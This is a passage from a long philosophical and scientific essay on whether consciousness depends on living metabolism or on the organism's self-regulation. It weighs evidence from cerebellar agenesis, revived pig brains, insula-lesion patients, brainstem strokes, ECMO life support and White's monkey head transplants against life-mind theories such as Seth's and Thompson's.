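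The contrast is a simplification, since the cerebellum has some internal feedback and exchanges signals with the cortex in loops. Nor has anyone established that two-way signaling is why the cortex matters to consciousness. But the two tissues are wired differently even though they are equally alive. A cerebellar granule cell and a cortical neuron both use glucose, pump ions, maintain a voltage across their membranes and replace their own proteins.

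A life-mind theorist might answer that counting neurons exaggerates how much of the brain is missing in a person without a cerebellum. Granule cells are so small that the person lacks only about a tenth of the usual brain tissue, and perhaps consciousness depends on how much living tissue there is. But an injury to a much smaller amount of tissue in the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma, so consciousness depends on which tissue is missing.

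### Pig brains four hours after slaughter

In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) studied the brains of young pigs slaughtered for food. They used about 300 brains, mostly to develop the method, and report results from 32 that received the final treatment.

The researchers flushed the blood from each head soon after death and kept the head on ice while they isolated the brain's blood supply. Four hours after death, they connected the arteries to a machine called BrainEx, which pumped fluid through the brain in pulses like a heartbeat. The fluid contained haemoglobin to carry oxygen and drugs to limit damage and cell death, but no blood cells. The researchers warmed the brain from 25°C to 37°C over about two hours and kept the fluid flowing for six hours in all.

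For comparison, the researchers pumped a simpler solution through some brains and left others untreated at room temperature until ten hours after death. The brains in both groups deteriorated badly. In the BrainEx group, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had about as many neurons as in brains examined one hour after death, and fewer of them were swollen.

| What they tested | How | Result in the BrainEx brains |
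|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | Gave nimodipine, a drug that widens them | Flow increased |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells | Injected a molecule from bacterial cell walls | The tissue released inflammatory signals |
| Metabolism | Compared the fluid entering the brain with the fluid leaving it | The brain took up oxygen and glucose and gave off carbon dioxide |
| Single neurons | Recorded from slices of hippocampus | Neurons fired when stimulated and received spontaneous signals |
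| The whole brain | Placed electrodes on its surface | No brain-wide activity at any time |

In the four pig brains measured, oxygen use was comparable to published values for living brains. Glucose use was above normal, perhaps because the cells were refilling their stores or producing energy without oxygen. A brain can apparently use oxygen at about the normal rate with no detectable brain-wide activity, which supports Stender's view that enough energy is necessary for awareness but not sufficient.

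It is less clear why the whole brains showed no electrical activity. The fluid contained drugs that block neural activity, and Vrselja and colleagues think these may have suppressed activity across the whole network. Preparing the slices washed the drugs out, which might explain why single neurons could fire when the intact brain showed no activity. In earlier experiments on living animals, electrical activity took longer to return after longer interruptions of blood flow, so six hours of perfusion may have been too short. The damage may also have been too great for the cells to work together again. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* notes that the evidence of working synapses comes from only a small number of neurons outside the brain.

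According to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, the absence of brain-wide activity rules out a return of consciousness. This is a reasonable inference on nearly every scientific theory, but it assumes that consciousness requires such activity. Vrselja and colleagues made the same assumption in their safeguards. They were ready to give an anaesthetic or cool the brain if organized activity appeared, to avoid any suffering, but they took no such precaution against the return of metabolism, which was the aim of the experiment.

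The pig brains are weaker evidence than the cerebellum, because they differed from a waking pig's brain in several ways. They had no bodies to regulate and no input from the senses, and they were given drugs that suppress firing. Functionalists and followers of Seth would therefore both expect them to be unconscious. The pig brains count most clearly against the idea that living neurons are enough for consciousness, because the treated brains were far more alive than the untreated ones but, as far as anyone can tell, no more conscious.

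In 2022 the Yale group extended the method to whole pigs, using a similar system called OrganEx an hour after the pigs' hearts had stopped, and restored some cellular functions in several organs. Another group sustained isolated brains with a fluid based on whole blood, and in some experiments connected a liver to the circuit. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* concludes that the liver helped to preserve both neurons and the electrical activity of the cortex. An isolated brain therefore need not be electrically silent. The liver seems to be an enabling condition, since it is not a plausible place for the experience to occur.

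### Hearts, kidneys and livers

If intense metabolism explained consciousness, the heart and kidneys would be better candidates than the brain, because they use more energy per kilogram. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2010), in *Specific metabolic rates of major organs and tissues across adulthood*, tested standard estimates of these rates on 131 healthy adults. They measured the mass of each person's organs with magnetic resonance imaging, multiplied it by the estimated rates, and compared the total with the person's measured energy use at rest. The predictions averaged 1,588 kilocalories a day and the measurements 1,575.

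| Organ or tissue | Average mass (kg) | Energy use (kcal per kg per day) | Total (kcal per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.31 | 440 | 136 |
| Kidneys | 0.29 | 440 | 128 |
| Brain | 1.33 | 240 | 319 |
| Liver | 1.39 | 200 | 278 |
| Skeletal muscle | 26.3 | 13 | 342 |

The totals in the last column are mass times rate. The test is indirect, because errors could cancel out and still give a correct total. Other estimates also differ. *Relating tissue/organ energy expenditure to metabolic fluxes in mouse and human* gives about 705 for the heart, 247 for the brain and 225 for the liver. In both sets of figures, the heart is well above the brain and the liver is only slightly below the brain.

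The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, although it is about 2% of the body's mass. But the liver uses nearly as much, and it also makes proteins, replaces its cells and adjusts its chemistry to the body's needs. By the standards of metabolism and self-production, the liver is as alive as the brain.

### Whether cellular life is supposed to be enough

Apart from biopsychists, life-mind theorists do not claim that living cells are enough for consciousness. Seth can therefore accept everything in the table, and neither a living cerebellum, a revived pig cortex nor a sponge is a counterexample to his view.

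The reply protects the claim that life is necessary for consciousness, but it means that being alive explains less about consciousness. Being alive cannot explain why losing some brain tissue abolishes experience while losing other tissue mainly spoils a person's balance, just as it cannot explain the differences in sleep and anaesthesia. Wiring and patterns of activity do differ in these comparisons, so they could explain the differences.

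A life-mind theorist can still distinguish the important tissue by what it does for the living animal. Regulating the body can't be enough by itself, because the kidneys help control blood pressure and the liver helps control blood sugar. On Seth's account, the regulation that matters is the kind the brain carries out by predicting the body's condition. If that is right, damage to the brain regions that do this should affect consciousness more than damage to other regions.

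## Brain regions that regulate the body and regions that do not

The visual cortex, at the back of the head, poses a problem for the view that consciousness depends on the brain's regulation of a living body. It matters greatly to experience, since people who lose their visual cortex lose their sight, but it does little to keep them alive. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure just above it, do much to keep people alive, and much of that work goes on without awareness.

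For example, when the blood becomes one or two per cent more concentrated than usual, cells in the hypothalamus respond and the brain releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Nobody feels this happen, but if the blood becomes still more concentrated, the person gets thirsty. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who describes feeling as an extended form of homeostasis in *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms* (2022), can say that feeling begins when internal adjustments are no longer enough and the animal has to act. Even on that view, regulation can go on without feeling, so something more than regulation must explain the thirst.

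### What "irrelevant to metabolism" means

Like every living part of the brain, visual cortex uses glucose and oxygen. It uses more of both when there is something to look at, and it begins to die within minutes if its blood supply stops. Critics sometimes say that visual cortex is irrelevant to metabolism, which is wrong if they mean that it does not itself metabolize.

The critics' objection makes sense only if they mean that visual cortex does not regulate the metabolism of the rest of the body, which is roughly true. Sight helps an animal find food and avoid being eaten, but so do its legs, and we don't say on that basis that leg muscles regulate the body.

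Understood this way, the objection applies to Seth's claim that experience arises from the brain's control of the body, but not to the view that consciousness depends on the metabolism inside each neuron, since neurons in visual cortex are as alive as any others.

### Losing sight

Primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Damage to it on one side of the brain removes sight from the opposite half of the visual field, and damage on both sides can cause complete blindness even when the eyes are healthy. Some patients with this damage still respond to things they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man known as T.N., who was blind across his whole visual field after two strokes destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides. He still walked down a corridor full of obstacles without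 hitting any.

Damage to visual areas further forward can remove one aspect of sight. A woman known as L.M., whom Josef Zihl and colleagues described in 1983, could see colours and shapes but had largely lost the ability to see movement. When she poured tea, the stream looked frozen to her. She lost movement and kept colour because of which cells her illness had destroyed and what signals they had carried, and nothing about the regulation of her body explains the difference.

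The Sprague effect in cats complicates the evidence from visual cortex. *Is the brainstem conscious?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2019) describes how a cat that has lost visual cortex on one side stops responding to half of its visual field. The cat then regains some of its abilities after a further, carefully placed injury to the upper brainstem, so some of the original loss must come from an upset balance between brain regions, not from the missing cortex itself. But T.N.'s case shows that it is possible to respond to objects without consciously seeing them, so the cat's recovery doesn't establish that it has visual experience again.

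T.N. could still hear, think and feel, so losing primary visual cortex removes one kind of experience but not the general capacity for it. SelfAwarePatterns also reports that the surgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex from patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, without ever seeming to interrupt their consciousness. Visual cortex is therefore good evidence that a region can shape experience without regulating the body. A life-mind theorist can still hold that there would be no experience at all unless some other region regulated the body.

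### Living without an insula

The insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples, is a natural place to look for such a region. Seth explains in his Nautilus article *We Are Beast Machines* that signals about heartbeat, blood pressure, blood chemistry and the stomach pass through deep brain regions to the insula. These signals reflect how well the brain is regulating the body. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the insula is the basis of all human awareness.

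In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (2012), Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues tested this proposal on a 57-year-old man they call R. In 1980 a viral infection of the brain had destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion and in monitoring one's own actions. It had also damaged much of his medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about themselves. A little of the left insula survived, but brain scans showed no sign that it was working normally. R's intelligence was in the normal range, although he could form almost no new memories.

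| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Researchers secretly dabbed black eye shadow on his nose and showed him a mirror 15 minutes later | He noticed it and wiped it off |
| 32 photographs, 16 of them including R at ages from 5 to 55 | He found himself in all 16 and never picked anyone else, on two consecutive days |
| The same pictures of him, cropped to show only the face | He recognized himself in 8 of 16 |
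| Tickling, by himself or by a researcher | The researcher's tickling felt stronger, as it does for most people |
| Judging how far he controlled a box moving on a screen | His ratings matched those of healthy people |
| A personality questionnaire, repeated after a year | His answers were about as consistent as healthy people's |

When asked what it was like to be him, R said, "I'm a normal person with a bad memory." Philippi and colleagues conclude that most aspects of self-awareness do not require any of the three regions.

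In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described another man. The same kind of infection had destroyed his insula on both sides, but he still reported pain, pleasure, hunger, thirst and sadness, and behaved accordingly. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports on a patient who kept the emotional side of pain after losing much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, a region important for fear.

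Such patients can be wrong about their own experience. R cannot smell or taste, but he insists that he can. Blindfolded, he could not tell a lemon from an unscented object, but as soon as he saw the lemon he said he could smell it. His word alone is therefore weak evidence that he has feelings. His behaviour is better evidence, since he laughed aloud and jerked his body when a researcher tickled his feet.

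Other studies find that damage to the insula does matter. *The perspectives of mapping and monitoring of the sense of self* reports that it can disturb the heart's rhythm and breathing and change a patient's personality, mood or sense of identity. Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, link it to reduced sensitivity to other people's emotions. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, a review, links damage to an area including the insula with poorer awareness of one's own impairments. This might be why R doesn't know he cannot smell.

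The most striking change is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognize pain but hardly react to it. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, doctors have reported about 30 cases since 1928. The brain damage often extends to the insula, but it usually includes neighbouring regions too. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could all identify a stimulus as painful but showed very little emotion about it.

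These findings suggest that the insula affects how things feel, although the effect varies widely between patients. None suggests that losing the insula ends experience. However, R had lost the cortex's main receiving area for signals from the body, while his brainstem and hypothalamus, which do most of the regulating, were largely intact. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel therefore suggest that feelings begin in the brainstem.

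### Less news from the body

Some people instead lose part of the connection between brain and body. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. When these patients stand up, their blood pressure falls and they may pass out. They regain consciousness when they lie down because blood reaches the brain again. Regulation of blood pressure is in this respect an enabling condition of consciousness, since patients can stay conscious without it by lying down.

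The patients' emotional lives seem to change only a little. In 2001 Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan found signs of slightly blunted emotion in a small group of patients. A later study by some of the same researchers found that patients did well on tests of recognizing emotions and making decisions.

High spinal injuries block most of the signals between the brain and the body below the neck. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, published interviews with 25 injured men. Many said that their anger and fear had weakened, and those with high injuries tended to report the greatest change. One man said that he still got angry, but without the heat, and called it "a mental kind of anger". In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with such injuries still reported intense emotions, some of them stronger than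 before. The men in Hohmann's study were comparing their present feelings with memories often years old, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' findings.

Neither condition cuts the brain off from the body completely. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain in the blood. But if experience were proportional to the amount of signalling between brain and body, these patients should be much less conscious than other people, and they are not.

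### Heartbeats and a faint pattern

A 2014 study suggests that bodily signals affect even vision. Hyeong-Dong Park and colleagues showed volunteers a pattern of stripes so faint that they often missed it. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields of the volunteers' brains and measured the response to each heartbeat just before the pattern appeared. Volunteers were more likely to see the stripes when two regions, one in the right parietal lobe and one in the anterior cingulate, responded more strongly to the heartbeat. Changes in heart rate and other bodily measurements did not explain the difference, and neither did the general excitability of the cortex.

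Park and colleagues suggest that the brain's responses to the heart help build a representation of the organism, which might be the basis of having a point of view. On this interpretation, body regulation contributes to seeing even though visual cortex does not regulate the body.

The experiment shows only that one brain signal predicts another event in the same brain. A passing change in attention might both strengthen the response to the heartbeat and make the stripes easier to see. R also has almost no anterior cingulate, and he sees well enough to find himself in a group photograph. This shows that he can have visual experience without one of the two regions, though not that he would detect faint stripes as often as other people.

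### Small injuries that cause coma

The best evidence for the importance of regulation comes from the brainstem. In 2003 Josef Parvizi and Antonio Damasio examined brain scans of 47 people who had suffered a brainstem stroke, nine of whom were in a coma. All nine had damage to the tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem, and seven had it on both sides. The damage was in the pons, and in some cases also in the midbrain above it. Of the 38 patients who were not in a coma, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum and the other nine had only a very small injury on one side.

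The area common to the coma patients' injuries includes the parabrachial nucleus, which relays signals from the internal organs. Philippi and colleagues list it among the nuclei that may produce what some neuroscientists call "primordial feelings" of the living body. If those feelings are the foundation of consciousness, this injury should abolish all experience.

But the area also includes cells that spread serotonin and noradrenaline through the cortex and help to keep it awake. A stroke there destroys these cells together with the parabrachial nucleus, so the coma may result from the loss of arousal rather than the loss of body signals. Damage to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, helps to separate these two explanations. The medulla contains the circuits that drive breathing and adjust the heart and blood pressure, yet damage confined to it does not cause a coma as long as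 oxygenated blood still reaches the brain. So losing the brainstem circuits that the body most needs to survive does not directly end consciousness.

In some children, fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, leaving an intact brainstem and almost no cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with five such children and their families. He saw them smile, laugh and cry, and respond to the people and events around them. Merker (2007) argues that a system in the upper brainstem is organized for conscious function, and that the cortex evolved to elaborate the contents of consciousness.

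If he is right, the capacity for experience depends on a region closely involved in regulating the body. However, doctors often regard these children as unaware, and smiles and cries are hard to interpret in a child who cannot speak. Most of the children also retain some cortex, and a brain that develops without the rest may organize itself unusually. Merker also attributes consciousness to more than body regulation. He thinks the upper brainstem plays a key part in combining what the animal needs with where things are and what it could do next. A system could in principle do this for goals that have nothing to do with a living body.

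### A nervous system with its own norms

The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno have argued that the nervous system is partly decoupled from metabolism. Metabolism builds neurons, fuels them and keeps them working, but it leaves open which of many possible patterns of activity occurs. For example, the glucose in a person's blood does not determine whether she is doing a sum or remembering a tune.

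A bacterium has less of this freedom, because a change in its energy supply can directly change how it swims. Animals benefit from the separation. For example, a gazelle that sees a lion has to run at once, whether or not its cells are short of energy.

Barandiaran and Moreno add that patterns of neural activity can sustain themselves. A habit, for example, leads to behaviour that strengthens it. The pattern then has a norm of its own, since some events help preserve it and others threaten it. What preserves the pattern may harm the body. A smoker's craving can maintain itself for decades while the smoking damages her lungs and the arteries that supply her brain. Barandiaran and Moreno place mental life in the maintenance of this neural organization, which depends on the body but does not simply serve it.

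Life-mind theorists may not see this as an objection. In *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Bogotá explains that enactive theorists call a system autonomous if its processes form a closed loop that keeps itself going. An autopoietic system is an autonomous system made of molecular processes. A nervous system could be autonomous in its activity, so the mind would repeat the organization of life at a new level, as life-mind continuity leads one to expect.

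But this way of saving the continuity makes metabolism less important. If the mind is defined as activity that sustains itself, the definition does not require cells to carry it out. Enactive theorists reply that things have meaning only for a being whose existence is precarious, as sugar does for a bacterium. However, a habit can also die out, and the smoker's case suggests that what matters to a mind need not follow from what its body needs.

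### Firing to use up energy

A life-mind theorist can also question whether neural activity is as independent of metabolism as Barandiaran and Moreno suppose. In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) note that neurons often fire for no apparent reason, even though firing uses a lot of energy. They suggest that some of these spikes protect the cell from the side effects of having too much energy.

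Mitochondria in neurons, as in other cells, make ATP from ADP, the molecule left over when ATP is used. A neuron that receives few signals uses little ATP, so little ADP comes back and production almost stops. Electrons then escape from the machinery that makes ATP and form reactive oxygen compounds, which can poison the cell. Very heavy energy use also produces these compounds, so a moderate rate of use is safest. Neurons are particularly vulnerable to a sudden surplus of ATP because they have no known long-term energy store and may spend up to 80% of their ATP on processing incoming signals. A spike uses ATP and releases ADP, which speeds production up again.

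How often a neuron needs to fire depends on how much energy each spike uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet neuron uses 10 units of energy per second less than the safest rate. If each spike uses 5 units, the neuron needs to fire twice per second to make up the difference, but if each uses 1 unit, it needs to fire ten times. Differences in energy budget could therefore produce many of the firing patterns that researchers observe.

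Chintaluri and Vogels present the idea that some spikes protect neurons as a hypothesis, supported by computer models and indirect evidence, although Seth cites their work as showing it. Low energy use raises the level of reactive oxygen compounds in other types of cell, but Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledge that nobody has observed this in neurons. They propose testing the hypothesis by silencing Purkinje cells with an electric current. If it is correct, ATP and then reactive oxygen compounds should build up, and more of the cells should die. They also expect exceptions, such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye, which do not signal by spikes.

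If they are right, metabolism affects when neurons fire as well as whether they can fire. But a protective spike restores the neuron's own balance, not the animal's, and it burns the animal's fuel whether the animal is well fed or starving. The proposal answers the critics only if consciousness depends on metabolism inside neurons. In that case the cerebellum is again a problem, because Purkinje cells are cerebellar neurons. Neurons also fire spontaneously in sleeping animals, in slices of brain and when grown in a dish.

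The hypothesis also allows for considerable decoupling. Chintaluri and Vogels note that a network with balanced excitation and inhibition can cancel stray spikes without affecting the information it carries. Many different patterns of thought could therefore keep the same neurons equally healthy.

### Contents and capacity

Regulating the body explains some of the contents of experience. Thirst, hunger and breathlessness are about the body's needs, and Hohmann's interviews suggest that the heat of anger comes partly from the body below the neck. But regulation does not explain why red looks different from green, or why L.M. could no longer see movement but could still see colour. Seth might answer that every experience includes some bodily feeling, even if other processes supply the rest. But patients with pain asymbolia still recognize a pain that no longer bothers them, so a sensation can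 at least partly survive the loss of its emotional character.

The evidence that regulation explains the capacity to have any experience is much weaker. It rests mainly on the upper brainstem, where the nuclei that receive signals from the body lie next to those that keep the cortex awake. Injuries there show that the region is necessary for waking consciousness in humans, but not which of its functions makes it necessary.

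The other cases do not show that regulation is unnecessary either. T.N., R and the men with spinal injuries had lost sight, a region of cortex, or some of the signals from the body, but they all still had a brainstem and a hypothalamus, and these regions went on regulating as much of the body as they could still reach.

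## People whose vital functions are run by machines

Patients can be wide awake while hospital machines do part of the work of a failing heart, lungs or kidneys. These patients still have experiences although their bodies no longer do all of their own upkeep. In Shewmon's brain-dead cases, by contrast, much of the body's upkeep continued without experience.

| Machine | Function it takes over | What patients do while it runs |
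|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Moving air in and out of the lungs | People with spinal injuries high in the neck live awake on one for years |
| Dialysis machine | Clearing waste, salts and surplus water from the blood | Most read, talk or doze through sessions of about four hours, usually three times a week |
| Total artificial heart | Pumping the blood | Some go home. The American Stan Larkin lived with one for 555 days before a transplant |
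| External oxygenation | Adding oxygen to the blood and removing carbon dioxide, sometimes with part of the pumping | Some talk, eat, exercise and make decisions about their treatment |

In external oxygenation, or ECMO, a pump draws blood from a large vein and pushes it past a membrane that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. The blood returns to the body through another tube. The machine does the lungs' work, and also some of the heart's if the blood returns to an artery rather than a vein. Doctors used to sedate nearly everyone on ECMO, but some now keep selected patients awake, especially those waiting for a lung transplant.

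Chierichetti, Santini and colleagues (2012) describe seven such patients in Milan, all fully awake, in *ECMO in nonintubated patients as a bridge to lung transplant*. At another hospital, 25 of the 64 patients who needed ECMO before a lung transplant were awake, according to *Long- and short-term clinical impact of awake extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*. The review *"Awake" extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* lists a series of ten patients who spent an average of 28 days on the machine. In the largest group, patients with failing hearts, 56 of 135 were awake when doctors connected them, and 45 of these stayed awake throughout, according to Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) in *Feasibility of veno-arterial extracorporeal life support in awake patients with cardiogenic shock*.

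Some patients rely on more than one machine. *Six-Year Single-Center Experience with ECMO Use in Various Strategies for Lung Transplantation* describes 12 awake patients, six of whom also used a ventilator, some continuously. In Feng's study, after statistical weighting, about 19% of the patients who were awake at the start also needed continuous blood filtration, a slow form of dialysis, though some may have been sedated by then.

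Feng and colleagues use "awake" to mean that a patient had no breathing tube, which is not a measure of awareness. Individual cases are better evidence. The physician Robert Truog described a 17-year-old in Boston whose transplanted lungs had failed, and who was fully conscious on ECMO and did his homework (Advisory Board, 2019). *Nurses' Interventions in Minimizing Adult Patient Vulnerability During Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* describes another patient who kept working using electronic devices. The Hastings Bioethics Forum discusses a man known as RD, whom a committee had turned down for a transplant. He was comfortable on the machine and wanted to stay on it. Jaramillo and Braus (2019), in *How Should ECMO Initiation and Withdrawal Decisions Be Shared?*, discuss a 20-year-old who also wanted to stay on ECMO. Such cases are hard for doctors because the patients understand their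 situation and have a say in what happens next.

### The objection from life support

Experience does not fade in these patients as machines take over more of the body's maintenance, as it should if it depended on how much an organism maintains itself. Critics conclude that experience does not depend on the whole body maintaining itself.

Kidney failure shows that awareness depends on the state of the blood. If kidney failure is left untreated, waste builds up in the blood, and the patient becomes drowsy and confused and may fall into a coma. Dialysis can usually reverse this. Once the blood is clean enough, it makes no difference to the patient's awareness whether a kidney or a filter cleaned it.

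A life-mind theorist can answer that all organisms depend on outside supplies. No animal makes its own oxygen, and a person on a ventilator still absorbs oxygen through her lungs, digests food, heals wounds and fights infections. So perhaps she still maintains herself, with help. Enactive theorists who think meaning comes from having something at stake can add that her existence has become more precarious, so she has at least as much at stake as before.

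These replies are reasonable, and they show that the cases refute only the strong view that an organism must do all its own upkeep to be conscious. A person can do without each function separately, but that does not show she could do without all of them together. People can live after losing either kidney, but not after losing both, unless a machine takes over. A stronger test would remove nearly the whole body at once.

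### Monkey heads on other monkeys' bodies

The American neurosurgeon Robert White came close to this in about 1970. *Cephalic exchange transplantation in the monkey* (White, Wolin and colleagues, 1971) describes operations on eight small rhesus monkeys under anaesthetic. The surgeons cut through each neck, including the spinal cord, and joined four of the heads to the bodies of other monkeys through the carotid arteries and jugular veins. No nerves connected a head to its new body. A ventilator kept the body breathing, and infused noradrenaline maintained its blood pressure.

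The four heads survived for 6 to 36 hours. Within three or four hours of the operation, they took food and tried to chew or swallow it. Their eyes followed people and objects, and they bit when something touched their mouths. Electrical recordings from the brain showed a pattern typical of wakefulness. When blood pressure fell below 40 millimetres of mercury, the heads became less responsive, though much of the electrical activity remained.

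Chewing and biting are weak evidence of awareness, because the brainstem can produce both by reflex. Following a moving object with the eyes is better evidence, and doctors treat it as a sign of minimal consciousness in brain-injured people. But White and colleagues did not score these responses or compare them with those of intact monkeys, and they studied only four heads.

Physiologists had long studied animals whose brains they had cut off from the spinal cord while leaving the head in place. In the discussion printed with the paper, the transplant surgeon Thomas Starzl asked White whether his monkeys behaved differently from those animals. White answered that they were more awake, partly because he had preserved the nerve that carries sensation from the face. Starzl still doubted that the behaviour was new, because some of the earlier animals had bitten him too. His remark makes White's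 observations more believable, since it means that other researchers had seen alert behaviour in heads without nerve connections to a body.

Parry's *Head transplants* traces such operations back to 1908, when the physiologist Charles Guthrie grafted one dog's head onto another dog's neck, and notes the controversy they have caused. The observations that make White's work scientifically interesting are also the basis for the ethical objection to it, because a monkey aware enough to watch the people around it could probably suffer.

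If the monkeys were aware, experience can continue even when the brain has no nerves to control the heart or lungs, and when brain and body come from different animals. But each head still had a living body, whose liver and kidneys regulated the blood. The head also kept its pituitary gland, which could release hormones into that blood. White and colleagues compared the monkeys' condition with that of a person who stays conscious on a ventilator after the spinal cord is severed high in the neck.

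### Why a vat might have to be a body

Philosophers often imagine going further and keeping a bare brain alive in a vat while a computer stimulates its nerve endings. Many think the brain would have the same experiences as before, which would make the body only an enabling condition. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) defend the enactive view by asking what such a vat would have to do.

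A vat would first have to keep the brain alive. Active neurons need more oxygen and glucose, so the blood supply has to change from place to place and moment to moment. In a body, the brain also helps control its overall supply. It can make the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood glucose, and the cortisol in turn affects the brain. The vat would need pumps, an oxygenator, a way of removing waste, and some equivalent of these feedback loops.

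The brain would therefore have to regulate the vat as well as depend on it. Cosmelli and Thompson stress that the brain generates most of its own activity, so no outside controller could know in advance what the brain will need. They also rely on proposals by Damasio and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp that a basic sense of self comes from the brain's monitoring and control of the body. If so, the loop between brain and vat would help produce the experience, and the smallest system sufficient for experience would be the brain and the vat together.

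The last requirement is a world to perceive. A computer would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move the eyes, without upsetting the chemical balance. Cosmelli and Thompson think the brain would need real sense organs and a means of movement that it controls. The "vat" would then be a substitute body, able to regulate itself and act in its surroundings.

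They call this a null hypothesis, meaning the assumption to keep until evidence overturns it. They claim more broadly that a whole living system of closely connected neural and non-neural parts is what suffices for consciousness. The argument shows that an isolated brain is much harder to imagine properly than philosophers tend to suppose, and it fits White's monkeys, whose heads each literally had a substitute body.

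Even if any machine that kept a brain conscious would have to be a substitute body, the body could still be only an enabling condition. The filament of an incandescent bulb burns out in air, so it needs the bulb to keep oxygen away. Any container that kept it glowing would have to be a substitute bulb, but the light would still come from the filament. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that the brain and the body change each other continually, so nobody has a clear way to separate what produces experience from what merely supports it. This is a fair point, and it counts equally against anyone who is sure that the brain is enough and anyone who is sure that the body is part of what produces experience.

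In a later version, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, accept that brain states might determine experience even if no one could ever separate a brain from a body, but they say an explanation should still include both. They compare a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach, which could go through its usual internal states without digesting anything. But dreams show that vivid experience, unlike digestion, which needs food, requires little from outside the organ at the time. An enactive theorist can answer that a dreamer's brain is still regulating her body.

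The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity changes in step with experience. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that the relevant experiments compare different experiences in people who are already awake, so they do not explain why a person is conscious at all. Their answer holds for studies of what people see or hear, but not for the brainstem injuries that cause coma. These injuries affect whether a person is conscious at all, and they are inside the brain.

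Thompson and Cosmelli also leave open whether a brain with cruder input from a substitute body would have some form of consciousness. Damasio, whom they quote, suspects that such a brain would have some kind of mind. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore make their strongest case for the claim that a brain needs a body to have experiences like ours.

Their most important concession, which a functionalist can accept, is that the substitute body need only be "sufficiently like ours in its functional organization", not made of the same material. They require the system to sustain itself and control its own interactions with the world, but they do not say that it must have living cells outside the brain. So even if they are right that a conscious brain needs a body, that body might consist of pumps, filters and sensors.

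### Where the patient ends

Peeters (2019), in *Steering away from multiple realization*, imagines a variation of the thought experiment in which one part of the substitute body keeps the brain alive, while a wireless link connects the brain to a part somewhere else that moves and senses. He thinks the whole would still be alive and would presumably have experiences like ours, so he doubts that the parts of a living being have to be close together.

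Conscious patients on ECMO raise the question of whether the machine counts as part of the patient. If it does, the self-maintaining system also seems to include the hospital's electricity supply and the nurse who adjusts the pump. If it does not, the patient is conscious without being a self-maintaining whole. A life-mind theorist could say that the machine belongs to the system only if it and the patient regulate each other, as Cosmelli and Thompson require. But staff usually set the flow of an ECMO pump, so by this test the machine would not belong to the system.

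*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests describing the boundary in terms of information, so that it would depend on whether a system forms a self-maintaining "informational individual", whatever the system is made of. This might settle where the patient ends, but it would mean giving up the idea that the individual has to be a living body.

### Falling back on the cell

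A life-mind theorist can also reply that the machines never replace the living brain. While the boy in Boston did his homework, his neurons were still breaking down glucose, pumping ions and rebuilding their membranes. So were the neurons in White's monkeys. On this view, the living thing that matters to experience is the cell, and the rest of the body only keeps it supplied.

The reply is correct about the facts, and life support cannot refute it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a view that would support the reply, in which single cells sense their surroundings, give them a subjective value and act to keep their own condition stable. But the reply shifts the claim from the life of the organism to the life of its cells. Seth's account of emotion concerns a brain that regulates a body, and Jonas wrote about an organism that has to keep going. Thirst is about the water in the whole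 animal, not in any one neuron. If the life that matters is the life of cells, these links between feeling and the body's needs no longer support the claim that life explains consciousness.

The presence of living cells is also a poor guide to where experience occurs, since the cerebellum is full of them but seems to contribute little to experience. A theorist who adds a condition about how the cells are connected must again explain what their being alive contributes.

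Some life-mind theorists also reject the move to cells. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses a system that connected living neurons to an engineered chassis and showed no sign of agency or understanding. The paper argues that neurons cut off from a body's metabolism and hormones merely process signals for whatever uses them. A functionalist would expect the same result, because a few cultured neurons do not have the organization of a brain. But if the paper is right, living neurons are not enough, and the theorist has to appeal to the whole organism again.

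Life support therefore makes it hard for theorists who locate experience in the whole living body to claim that the body must maintain itself. They can still claim that a conscious brain must have a body to regulate, since every awake patient has one, no matter how many of its functions machines perform. But if Thompson and Cosmelli are right that only the body's organization matters, that body could itself be a machine.

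## A robot that maintains and repairs itself

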